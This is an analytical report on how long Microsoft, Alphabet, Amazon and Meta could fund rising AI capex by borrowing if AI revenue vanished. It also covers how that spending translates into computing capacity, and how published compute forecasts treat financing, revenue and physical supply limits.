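If the four hyperscalers lost their AI revenue but kept raising capex by 30% a year, their combined debt would reach two years of EBITDA around November 2028 and three years around October 2029. Amazon's debt would reach two years of EBITDA in August 2027, and Microsoft's would not until October 2030. These dates depend mostly on how fast capex grows. If the companies held capex at its 2026 level, their combined debt would never reach even two years of EBITDA.

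### Adding up the gaps

A company's runway ends when its yearly funding gaps add up to all the money it can borrow:

gap in year 1 + gap in year 2 + … + gap in year n = borrowing room

If capex starts at C and grows at a yearly rate g, while operating cash flow starts at F and grows at a rate f, the gap in year t is

gap = C(1 + g)ᵗ − F(1 + f)ᵗ + payments to shareholders + interest on new debt

Suppose a company has capex of 100 and operating cash flow of 100 in 2026, and its cash flow grows 10% a year. The table leaves out interest and payments to shareholders.

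| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex growing 30% | Total gap so far | Capex growing 70% | Total gap so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 110 | 130 | 20 | 170 | 60 |
| 2028 | 121 | 169 | 68 | 289 | 228 |
| 2029 | 133 | 220 | 155 | 491 | 586 |
| 2030 | 146 | 286 | 294 | 835 | 1,275 |

If the company could borrow 200 and borrowed evenly through each year, it would reach that limit at the end of April 2030 with capex growing 30% a year, or at the end of October 2028 with capex growing 70%. Doubling the limit to 400 would add only about 14 months in the slower case and eight months in the faster one. Each extra dollar of credit would last less time than the one before because the company would need to borrow more every year. In the faster case, it would need 358 in 2029 alone.

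If capex stayed at 100, the company would have 10 left over in 2027 and would never need to borrow.

The hyperscalers would begin the stress test in a weaker position than the company in the example, because without AI revenue their operating cash flow is just under 80% of their capex. If that company had started with cash flow of 80, room of 200 would have run out in October 2029 in the slower case, about seven months sooner.

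### The four companies in dollars

The dollar version uses the earlier estimates of cash flow, EBITDA and debt. Microsoft's debt includes the $25 billion of bonds it sold in late October, which are not in Brill's count of 2026 bond sales.

| $ billion a year, except debt | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex in 2026 | 158 | 200 | 220 | 140 | 718 |
| Operating cash flow without AI revenue | 186 | 119 | 127 | 131 | 564 |
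| Dividends | 27 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 42 |
| EBITDA without AI revenue | 163 | 134 | 120 | 124 | 541 |
| Debt | 65 | 127 | 161 | 84 | 437 |

For Alphabet and Meta, the table uses the midpoint of the capex range each company has given. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, which includes robots and satellites as well as data centers, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Microsoft's plan counts some leases, so the table uses four times its cash payments in the September quarter. Alphabet's cash flow that quarter was unusually low relative to its profit, but Rijo's figures for the first nine months of 2026 give almost the same annual rate, about $169 billion before removing AI revenue.

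The calculation assumes that cash flow and EBITDA from the legacy businesses grow 10% a year. Google Services revenue grew 11% in the September quarter, Xinhua reported. Microsoft's office software and Meta both grew faster than 10%. Amazon's sales grew 6% in North America and 5% abroad, though the earlier Prime Day held both figures down.

Dividends stay the same, and new debt costs 5% a year. The companies buy back no shares, sell no new ones and keep their savings as a reserve. Operating cash flow already reflects interest on their existing debt, so the calculation adds interest only on what they borrow from 2027 onward. With capex growing 30% a year, the combined accounts would look like this:

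| $ billion, without AI revenue | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 933 | 1,213 | 1,578 |
| Operating cash flow | −620 | −682 | −751 |
| Dividends | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Interest on new debt | 0 | 18 | 47 |
| **Funding gap** | **355** | **591** | **916** |
| Debt at the end of the year | 792 | 1,383 | 2,299 |
| EBITDA | 595 | 655 | 720 |
| **Leverage (debt ÷ EBITDA)** | **1.3** | **2.1** | **3.2** |

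The companies would borrow $916 billion in 2029, nearly as much as in 2027 and 2028 combined. Their borrowing limit, a multiple of EBITDA, also rises, but EBITDA grows by only $54 billion to $65 billion a year.

A rating agency might downgrade the companies at about the same time, November 2028. FactSet puts the usual downgrade thresholds for the four companies at net debt (debt minus cash) of 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA. With $420 billion of cash, their net debt would pass 1.0 times EBITDA in June 2028 and 1.5 times in January 2029.

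### Amazon first, Microsoft last

In the combined figures, Microsoft's unused credit counts as if Amazon could borrow against it, so the next table shows each company separately. It adds a path based on the forecasts Bloomberg collected, in which capex rises 39% in 2027 and 8% in 2028, then stays level. Each cell gives the months when debt would reach two and then three times EBITDA.

| Without AI revenue | Analysts' capex path | Capex growing 30% a year | Capex growing 70% a year |
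|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Jul 2027 / Jun 2028 | Aug 2027 / Jun 2028 | May 2027 / Jan 2028 |
| Alphabet | Jan 2028 / Mar 2029 | Feb 2028 / Jan 2029 | Sep 2027 / Mar 2028 |
| Meta | Never / never | Oct 2029 / Oct 2030 | May 2028 / Jan 2029 |
| Microsoft | Never / never | Oct 2030 / Oct 2031 | Nov 2028 / May 2029 |
| **All four combined** | **Dec 2028 / never** | **Nov 2028 / Oct 2029** | **Jan 2028 / Jul 2028** |

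Errors in the inputs could easily move the calculated months by half a year or more. The order of the companies is more reliable. Amazon comes first on every path because it starts with the most debt and the largest gap between capex and legacy cash flow.

Even with AI revenue included, S&P's analysis also points to Amazon. Nangle (2026), in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, reads S&P's charts as showing that Amazon could lose its AA rating by 2027 unless earnings pick up or capex slows. Alphabet has the most room before a downgrade in S&P's projections, but it comes second in the stress test because so much of its recent growth came from Google Cloud. Microsoft has plenty of capacity to repay, but S&P would reconsider its AAA rating once its debt and similar commitments passed about one year of EBITDA.

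Meta would reach both limits sooner if leases were counted as debt. Its leases that have not yet begun are worth about $246 billion today, which would already put it over the lower limit. With capex growing 30%, it would reach the higher limit in October 2028, two years earlier than in the table.

Under the analysts' projections, the four companies' combined leverage would peak at about 2.75 in 2031 if capex stayed level and the legacy businesses kept growing. Lenders would have to accept debt well above today's level for several years, but borrowing would eventually slow even without AI revenue.

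### What the companies could afford at the limit

A company that reaches its debt limit can keep building, but only with its own cash and the extra debt that growing earnings allow:

affordable capex = operating cash flow − dividends − interest on new debt + (limit × yearly increase in EBITDA)

If Amazon reached two times EBITDA in August 2027 and then held its leverage steady, it could afford this much in 2028:

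153 − 0 − 5 + (2 × 13.2) = about $175 billion

That is 39% below the $286 billion annual rate it would have been spending in 2027, and 21% below its plan for 2026. Together, the four could afford about $796 billion of capex in 2029, a third less than in 2028 but 11% more than in 2026. Running out of borrowing room would therefore cause a sharp cut, and then spending could grow again at roughly the pace of the legacy businesses.

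Managers who saw the limit coming could avoid the cut by raising capex more slowly from the start. The four companies could increase capex by about 11% a year and keep combined debt within two times EBITDA through 2030. If the limit were three times EBITDA, they could increase capex by about 19% a year. Both rates are far below the 70% that Epoch AI measured.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The starting case is the four companies combined, with capex growing 30% a year and a limit of two times EBITDA.

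| Change | Limit reached | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nov 2028 | – |
| Capex stays at its 2026 level | Never | – |
| Capex grows 15% a year | Jan 2030 | 15 months later |
| Capex grows 70% a year | Jan 2028 | 9 months earlier |
| Debt limit of 1 × EBITDA | May 2027 | 18 months earlier |
| Debt limit of 3 × EBITDA | Oct 2029 | 12 months later |
| Leases not yet begun at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta count as debt | Oct 2027 | 13 months earlier |
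| AI revenue stays at today's level instead of disappearing | Nov 2029 | 12 months later |
| Low estimate of legacy cash flow | Feb 2028 | 8 months earlier |
| High estimate of legacy cash flow | Apr 2029 | 5 months later |
| Legacy businesses grow 5% a year | Jul 2028 | 4 months earlier |
| Legacy businesses grow 15% a year | Mar 2029 | 5 months later |
| Companies spend half their savings | Mar 2029 | 4 months later |
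| Companies stop paying dividends | Jan 2029 | 2 months later |
| New debt costs 10% instead of 5% | Oct 2028 | 11 days earlier |

Capex growth matters most because without it, the companies could keep spending indefinitely. If capex stayed at $718 billion, they would still need to borrow about $245 billion by the end of 2029, since their legacy cash flow starts below capex. After that, growth in advertising, retail and software would cover the whole cost.

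The choice of debt limit has the next-largest effect. It is a judgment about what lenders, rating agencies and managers would accept, so better accounting data would not settle it. Interest rates barely matter over two years, because the companies would owe little new debt for most of that time.

*Could AI face a liquidity crisis in 2027?* (Feng, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler test of the four hyperscalers and Oracle. If capex were $770 billion in 2026 and $1.19 trillion in 2027, and the companies spent 95% of their operating cash flow on it, they would need $558 billion from other sources over the two years. Holding 2027 capex at the 2026 level would reduce that gap to $138 billion, while spending all of their operating cash flow would reduce it only to $484 billion.

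Feng's test is more lenient than the stress test because its projection of total operating cash flow includes cash from AI customers. It also does not account for borrowing limits, so it measures the size of the gap but not how long the companies could cover it.

### How published forecasts compare

Several forecasters expect big technology companies to spend more than they earn for the next year or two. The forecasters' totals differ partly because they cover different companies.

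| Forecast | Companies | Capex | Cash flow | What it assumes about AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murugaboopathy and Dogra, July 2026 | The four and Oracle | Up $534 billion from 2025 to 2027 | Operating cash flow up $340 billion | Analysts' forecasts, which include AI sales |
| FactSet, July 2026 | The four and Oracle | Over $690 billion in fiscal 2026, over $900 billion by fiscal 2028 | Near zero or negative free cash flow in fiscal 2026, except at Alphabet and Microsoft | Recovery depends on when AI profits overtake spending |
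| S&P, August 2026 | The four, Oracle and SpaceX | Over $1.3 trillion by 2027 | Negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, recovery in 2029 | Revenue growth speeds up in 2028 |
| Brill, November 2026 | "Hyperscalers", not listed | Growth slows after 2027 | Free cash flow of about −$200 billion in 2027, positive by 2029 | EBITDA grows 30% a year |
| Moody's, November 2026 | The four, Oracle and CoreWeave | $800 billion in 2026, over $1 trillion in 2027 | $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026 | Demand for AI computing stays strong in 2027 |

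The S&P row comes from S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), and the Moody's row from a Chinese-language news report, 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026).

Murugaboopathy and Dogra calculate that capex will rise by $1.57 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow between 2025 and 2027. In the stress test with 30% growth, the figure would be $3.80 in 2027. If capex follows the analysts' path, the four companies' free cash flow without AI revenue would be about −$380 billion that year, nearly twice the deficit Brill forecasts.

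For the four companies alone, The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) put capex at $700 billion in 2026 and reported Wall Street forecasts of more than $1 trillion in 2027. That would be growth of over 40%, so spending in the 30% case initially grows more slowly than analysts expect, but it grows faster later. In that case, the four companies would spend about $6.5 trillion over the five years to 2030, whereas the Bloomberg forecasts add up to about $5.4 trillion for five companies. CFO Dive reports a similar estimate of $5.3 trillion from Visible Alpha. None of these forecasts is close to 70% annual growth, which would take the four companies' capex above $2 trillion in 2028.

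Forecasts of capex have mostly been too low, however. Analysts' estimates for the four companies and Oracle in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. Earlier in 2026, S&P expected the same five companies to reach $1 trillion of capex only in 2029, and cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). By August, S&P expected capex of more than $1.3 trillion by 2027 and had pushed the recovery back to 2029. The August forecast added SpaceX to the group, which accounts for some of the increase in capex, but probably not most of it.

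Errors of this size matter because how long the companies can keep spending depends more on capex growth than on anything else. If capex levels off in 2028 as planned, they should be able to sustain it comfortably, but analysts have repeatedly had to push back the slowdown in their forecasts.

### What a recovery by 2029 would require

S&P and Brill both expect free cash flow to recover by 2029, but both forecasts assume that AI revenue arrives. They don't show that the companies would need to borrow for only another two years without that revenue. Nangle reports that the six companies in S&P's study do not disclose their returns on AI investment, so S&P has to assume that the investment will turn into EBITDA.

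Brill assumes growth of 30% a year, which would raise the four companies' EBITDA from $712 billion to about $1.56 trillion over three years. Legacy businesses growing 10% a year would supply $720 billion of that total, and AI would have to supply most of the remaining $840 billion.

A smaller amount of AI revenue would be enough for the four to break even in 2029 if capex followed the analysts' path:

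1. Capex would be about $1,081 billion and legacy operating cash flow $751 billion, leaving $330 billion to find before dividends and interest on new debt.
2. Today's AI revenue of $172 billion a year would supply about $137 billion, at 80 cents of cash per dollar, because the stress test already includes the cost of running the data centers.
3. New AI revenue would bring in about 50 cents per dollar after running costs and tax, so the companies would need another $386 billion of it to supply the remaining $193 billion.

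Their AI revenue would have to reach about $558 billion a year, just over three times today's level. That would require growth of 48% a year, somewhat slower than the 56% by which revenue at Azure, Google Cloud and AWS grew over the past year. A recovery by 2029 is therefore a reasonable forecast if AI sales keep growing at close to their recent pace, but the forecast doesn't cover what would happen if growth slowed.

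If AI revenue stopped growing but didn't disappear, the four companies' combined debt would peak at about 1.6 times EBITDA on the analysts' capex path and never reach the lower limit. Amazon's own debt would still reach it in September 2028, and Alphabet's in March 2030.

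## How much computing capacity would the money buy?

Even without AI revenue, the four hyperscalers could buy more computing power every year, because chips keep improving. They could raise capex by about 11% a year through 2030 and keep their combined debt at or below twice their EBITDA. The computing power they buy each year would then grow about 1.6-fold annually, compared with recent growth of about 2.5-fold across the industry. Growth in the total computing power in use would slow later than growth in purchases, because chips from earlier years would keep running.

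### From dollars to computing power

A limit on spending becomes a limit on computing through one multiplication:

growth in computing bought = growth in spending × improvement in computing per dollar

Epoch AI uses the sales and prices of 24 kinds of AI chips to estimate how fast performance per dollar is improving. For each quarter, it divides the peak performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Company accounts do not adjust capex for inflation, so the unadjusted rate of 45% is the better match for capex figures.

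According to the quarterly figures, buyers spent $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63% (both in 2025 dollars). Each dollar bought 91% more performance than in 2024, so the computing power sold grew 3.1-fold (1.63 × 1.91).

Performance per dollar improves unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The table shows how much the rate of improvement affects the computing capacity the money would buy.

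| Growth in spending | Yearly growth in computing bought, if chips improve 45% | Time to double | If chips improve 6% | If chips improve 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (recent capex trend) | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 30% | 1.9-fold | 13 months | 1.4-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 23% (recent trend in operating cash flow) | 1.8-fold | 14 months | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 10% (assumed growth of the legacy businesses) | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 1.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
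| 0% | 1.5-fold | 22 months | 1.1-fold | 2.0-fold |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also finds 2.5-fold growth in quarterly chip sales since 2024, measured by computing power. The match is partly coincidence, because the four companies are not the only buyers of chips and they buy much else. Growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

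Better chips would also partly offset a sudden cut in spending. In the stress test with capex growing 30% a year, the four companies could afford about a third less capex in 2029 than in 2028. They would buy only about 5% less computing power if chips improved 45% that year, but about 30% less if chips improved 6%.

Alphabet and Amazon may get more from a limited budget because they design some of their own chips. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. For Amazon's Trainium2, the ratio was 1.9. These ratios overstate the advantage of the companies' own chips, because Epoch AI counts only what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. Peak performance also differs from speed on real work. Still, Amazon, which would run out of borrowing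 room first, could offset part of a spending cut by buying more Trainium chips.

### What the capex pays for

Companies usually measure a data center's size by its electrical power. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear plant. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for servers and other computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the site's electricity. Published costs per gigawatt can therefore differ widely just because one uses server power and another uses total power.

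AI accounts for about 75% of 2026 capex at the four hyperscalers and Oracle, according to an estimate cited in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, by Microsoft researchers St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026). The next table applies that share to the four companies' $718 billion. It divides the AI portion using the $30 billion and $14 billion above, and uses FactSet's figure of 60% for all computing equipment.

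| What the four companies buy in 2026 | $ billion | Share of capex |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers, chips and networks | 367 | 51% |
| AI buildings, power equipment and cooling | 171 | 24% |
| Other computing equipment | 64 | 9% |
| Other assets, such as warehouses and offices | 116 | 16% |
| **Total** | **718** | **100%** |

The AI portion, $539 billion, would pay for about 12 gigawatts of server capacity. All the AI chips in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* at the start of 2026 would draw just over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of their servers. If the four companies leased some of their buildings, landlords would pay for those buildings, and the same money could equip more than 12 gigawatts. If they leased every building, it would equip about 18 gigawatts.

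The research firm Bernstein estimates that, among the smaller costs, generators and turbines make up about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, and backup power supplies and cooling 4% each, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

Better chips do not make buildings or transformers cheaper. If new chips were 45% better per dollar but did no more computing per watt, a dollar spent on a whole data center would buy only 27% more computing. In practice, new chips usually do more per watt, so the same building can hold more computing power. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn estimates a one-gigawatt data center with Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion. That is close to the $44 billion for current equipment.

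For a whole data center, a reasonable working figure is therefore a 40% annual improvement in computing per dollar. If spending grew by 70%, 23% or 10% a year, the computing bought each year would be 2.4, 1.7 or 1.5 times the previous year's.

### The effect of higher memory prices

Epoch AI's price data end in 2025, so they miss the rise in memory prices in 2026. When the price of one component rises, the computing that each dollar buys falls to

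1 ÷ (1 + component's share of the cost × price increase)

of its earlier level. Bernstein estimates that memory makers receive 3% to 4% of the cost of a data center with Nvidia's GB200 chips. If the share was 3.5% and memory prices tripled, an increase of 200%, each dollar would buy about 7% less computing.

The effect on Microsoft was larger. By April, higher component prices had raised its planned spending for 2026 from $165 billion to $190 billion, so each dollar bought 13% less. If memory was initially 3.5% of the cost, its price would have had to rise more than fivefold to cause that alone. Other components probably became more expensive too, and memory may account for a larger share of the price of Microsoft's ordinary servers than of AI servers.

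If all four companies lost 13% of their purchasing power in a year when chips improved 45%, the net improvement would be only 26%. Growth would slow while prices were rising. If prices then stayed high, growth would recover, but from a lower level.

Shortages of memory and of packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A financing squeeze could ease those shortages. If the companies all ordered less, memory would probably become cheaper, and each dollar they still spent would buy more computing capacity.

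### Yearly purchases and the total in use

AI developers can use chips bought over many years, not just the latest year's. Counting the older chips matters most when spending stops growing. Suppose Alder, the invented company, increased its purchases of computing power 2.5-fold a year until it was buying 100 units a year, then kept its spending flat. Suppose also that each chip works for six years.

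| Year after spending stops growing | Bought | Retired | Total in use, if chips stop improving | Growth in total | Total in use, if chips improve 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 166 | – | 166 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 265 | 60% | 310 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 | 362 | 37% | 518 |
| 3 | 100 | 6 | 456 | 26% | 816 |
| 4 | 100 | 16 | 540 | 18% | 1,242 |
| 5 | 100 | 40 | 600 | 11% | 1,843 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 600 | 0% | 2,673 |

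Even if chips stopped improving, Alder's total would more than triple over five years. The first chips it retires would barely reduce the total, because they come from years when it bought very little. Retirements would not equal purchases until the sixth year. If chips lasted four years instead of six, the total would stop growing two years earlier, at 400 units.

If chips kept improving 45% a year, total computing capacity would keep growing, but its growth would slow from 2.5-fold a year to 1.9-fold in the first year and eventually to 1.45-fold. Alder would still need money to replace old chips, but each new chip would be much more powerful than the one it replaced.

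Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than recent purchases have grown. That rate includes the surge in purchases in 2023, so growth should slow toward the 2.5-fold rate of purchases even if financing is plentiful.

### The delay between payment and operation

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. But Quartz (2026) reported that xAI planned to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months.

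Suppose Alder builds a data center with one gigawatt of server power. It spends $14 billion on the building, power equipment and cooling over two years, then $30 billion on servers as they arrive. If lenders refused to finance new sites today, Alder could still open the ones it had started, as long as it could pay for their servers. The refusal would not reduce the computing power Alder adds until the third year.

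If Alder could not afford the servers either, it would stop adding capacity within months and be left with empty buildings. To avoid that, it would probably cancel sites where it had spent little and finish those that were nearly ready. Existing orders, such as Meta's for 2027, would also keep some equipment arriving. A squeeze that began in early 2027 would probably have its largest effect on computing power in 2029 or later.

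### Other builders and the laboratories' share

The world's computing power depends on more than the four companies' budgets. These companies and Oracle together held about 71% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2, belongs to none of them.

If computing power grew 1.6-fold in a year at the five companies and 2.5-fold everywhere else, the world total would grow about 1.9-fold. But the conditions in the stress test would probably hurt many of the other builders more, since they have no older business to pay for construction.

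AI laboratories could also take a larger share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers combined probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI doubled its share over two years, its computing would grow 2.3-fold a year even if the world total grew only 1.6-fold. The laboratories could not keep doubling their share for long, and in the stress test they would struggle to pay for the extra computing. Google and Meta could more easily increase their share by giving their own AI researchers chips that customers no longer wanted to rent.

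### Better models without more computing

Improvements in algorithms let developers train better models with the same computing power. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that such improvements have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

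A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. That is about 2% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions that used more. The final training run is also only part of the cost, because developers need computing power to test ideas and serve customers. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

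How much a spending slowdown would matter therefore depends on whether algorithms could keep improving at the same rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, meaning that developers need a sixth as much computing each year for the same result. Multiplying that by growth in computing gives growth in effective computing:

| | Growth in computing | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective computing |
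|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 15-fold |
| Slower purchases, same algorithmic progress | 1.6-fold | 6-fold | 10-fold |
| Slower purchases, slower algorithmic progress | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |

The last row uses the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which growth in research computing limits how fast algorithms improve. If that growth slows from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency both take about twice as long to double.

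Research labor, including work done by AI, could make up for some of the missing computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With half the computing and the same labor, progress would be 27% slower. Restoring the original pace would take about 1.8 times as much labor. AI systems might supply the extra labor, but the evidence from Anthropic is disputed. METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50% if Anthropic also increased its research computing to keep up with its more productive researchers.

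## Should compute forecasts model financing, revenue or both?

Compute forecasts should model both financing and revenue. AI revenue affects how much companies want to spend and how much they can raise, but the four hyperscalers earn enough from their older businesses to keep building for years after AI revenue disappoints. If AI revenue keeps growing at its recent pace, shortages of chips and equipment will probably limit spending until 2028. If it stops growing in 2027, managers will probably cut spending in 2028 while lenders are still willing to finance more. Few published forecasts of computing capacity allow for either case.

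### AI revenue as the limit

In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that investors will expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before each new step, because nobody knows what customers would pay for the output of a data center a thousand times larger than today's. If investors misjudge demand, they then lose the money spent on one step rather than on the whole plan.

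They have to wait longer for the results as the steps get larger, because bigger projects need things that take longer to build. Epoch AI gives these rough lead times:

| One laboratory's investment in computing | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
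| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

If a company multiplies its computing by k at each step and waits L years to see the results, it grows each year by a factor of

k^(1/L)

If each tenfold increase in scale has a two-year lead time, computing can grow 3.2-fold a year. With a four-year lead time, it can grow only 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing at the time of the essay, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

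Vladimir Nesov also expects a slowdown in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), but bases this on the cost of the largest training systems. That cost was growing about 2.35-fold a year, which would take it to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks companies might pay the 2028 cost, but would pay the 2030 cost only if AI had become far more capable and commercially successful. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would increase the computing power of these systems about 1.4-fold a year, down from 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

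The hyperscalers sped up their capex in 2026, before most of the data centers they had ordered in 2025 could have earned much. Epoch AI notes that lead times can shrink, since xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days and a company can apply for permits before it has raised the money. Managers can also judge demand from signed orders, such as Microsoft's $677 billion backlog, before a data center opens. But much of that backlog depends on OpenAI's own revenue and investors.

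### Credit as the limit

Brill argues that the pace of construction depends partly on whether investors keep buying new bonds. Lenders are already more selective. They want faster repayment, stronger lease terms and more collateral, and they prefer completed projects to unfinished ones. A developer that cannot borrow during construction cannot build, even if customers are waiting.

In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from the Anthropic deals that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, because lenders had committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend the chip deal to be the first of many, which together would support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for AI laboratories through 2028. If each gigawatt cost as much as the first deal, $34.5 billion, 20 gigawatts would cost $690 billion, almost three times what the four hyperscalers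 and Oracle raised from bonds in the first eleven months of 2026.

The two views overlap because both depend on AI revenue. Brill's main worry is that companies will build ahead of demand, and Epoch AI expects larger deals to follow if the laboratories and their market keep growing. FactSet expects outside financing to matter most in the short and medium term, and capex in the long run to depend on how quickly AI sales catch up.

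### Physical supply as the limit

The data-center researcher Jonathan Koomey told Fortune in 2025 that money can move in a day but the equipment it buys takes much longer to arrive, Ma reported. Waits for turbines, transformers, cooling systems and high-voltage equipment had by then stretched into years. Koomey expects manufacturers to catch up eventually, as they have after earlier surges in investment. Quartz (2026) reported in May that manufacturers still could not supply enough equipment for the American power grid, including large transformers.

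Chips may become easier to get before grid connections do. The energy research firm Enverus expects annual production of AI chips to rise from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35, according to EnergyNow (2026). That is growth of about 54% a year, or 47% to 62% for the range. Enverus considers advanced packaging the main near-term shortage.

Rising prices support the view that supply was the limit in 2026. By May, the cost of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Customers would not have paid more if spare chips had been available. But supply can also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of those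 shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

Supply also depends on expected revenue, but with a long delay. A chipmaker that starts building a factory today has to believe customers will want its chips in about five years. For the next year or two, supply is nearly fixed whatever happens to AI revenue.

### How published forecasts treat money

Many forecasters extend a trend and assume that someone will pay for it. In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. It considered limits on electricity, chip production, training data and the unavoidable delays inside a very large computation, but not limits on financing. In another study, of a government-led "Manhattan Project" for AI, Epoch AI assumed that investors and politicians would support spending the same share of the economy as the original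 project or the Apollo program.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that, if the trend continues, the largest single system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. It treats the power as harder to secure than the money. Whitfill and colleagues start from OpenAI's projection of its computing. That projection presumably reflects what OpenAI thinks it can afford, but their model doesn't adjust it for how much OpenAI earns.

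Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) goes further and compares spending with revenue. The cost of training the leading models had been growing two- to threefold a year, and the largest AI developers' revenue had grown at about the same rate. If both trends continued, developers would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, enough to match the investment. Epoch AI calls investment a key uncertainty, and says that a downturn might lead companies to train fewer large models and earn money from existing ones. But the forecast uses the revenue comparison only as a check, so a revenue shortfall would not automatically reduce projected spending.

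Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the whole economy, calculates the best amount to invest instead of extending a trend. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital. The planner's goal is to maximize the value people get from consumption over time, with later years counting for less. Building very quickly costs extra, but the planner can use the whole economy's savings and doesn't have to raise money from lenders or shareholders.

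As a result, the level of investment that is optimal in the model can be far more than any company could raise. One of the model's results is that it would be optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, which Epoch AI itself calls dubious in the lead-times essay. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much work AI can automate and lets it learn from what happens. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment, which brings the model closer to real companies, which expand in steps.

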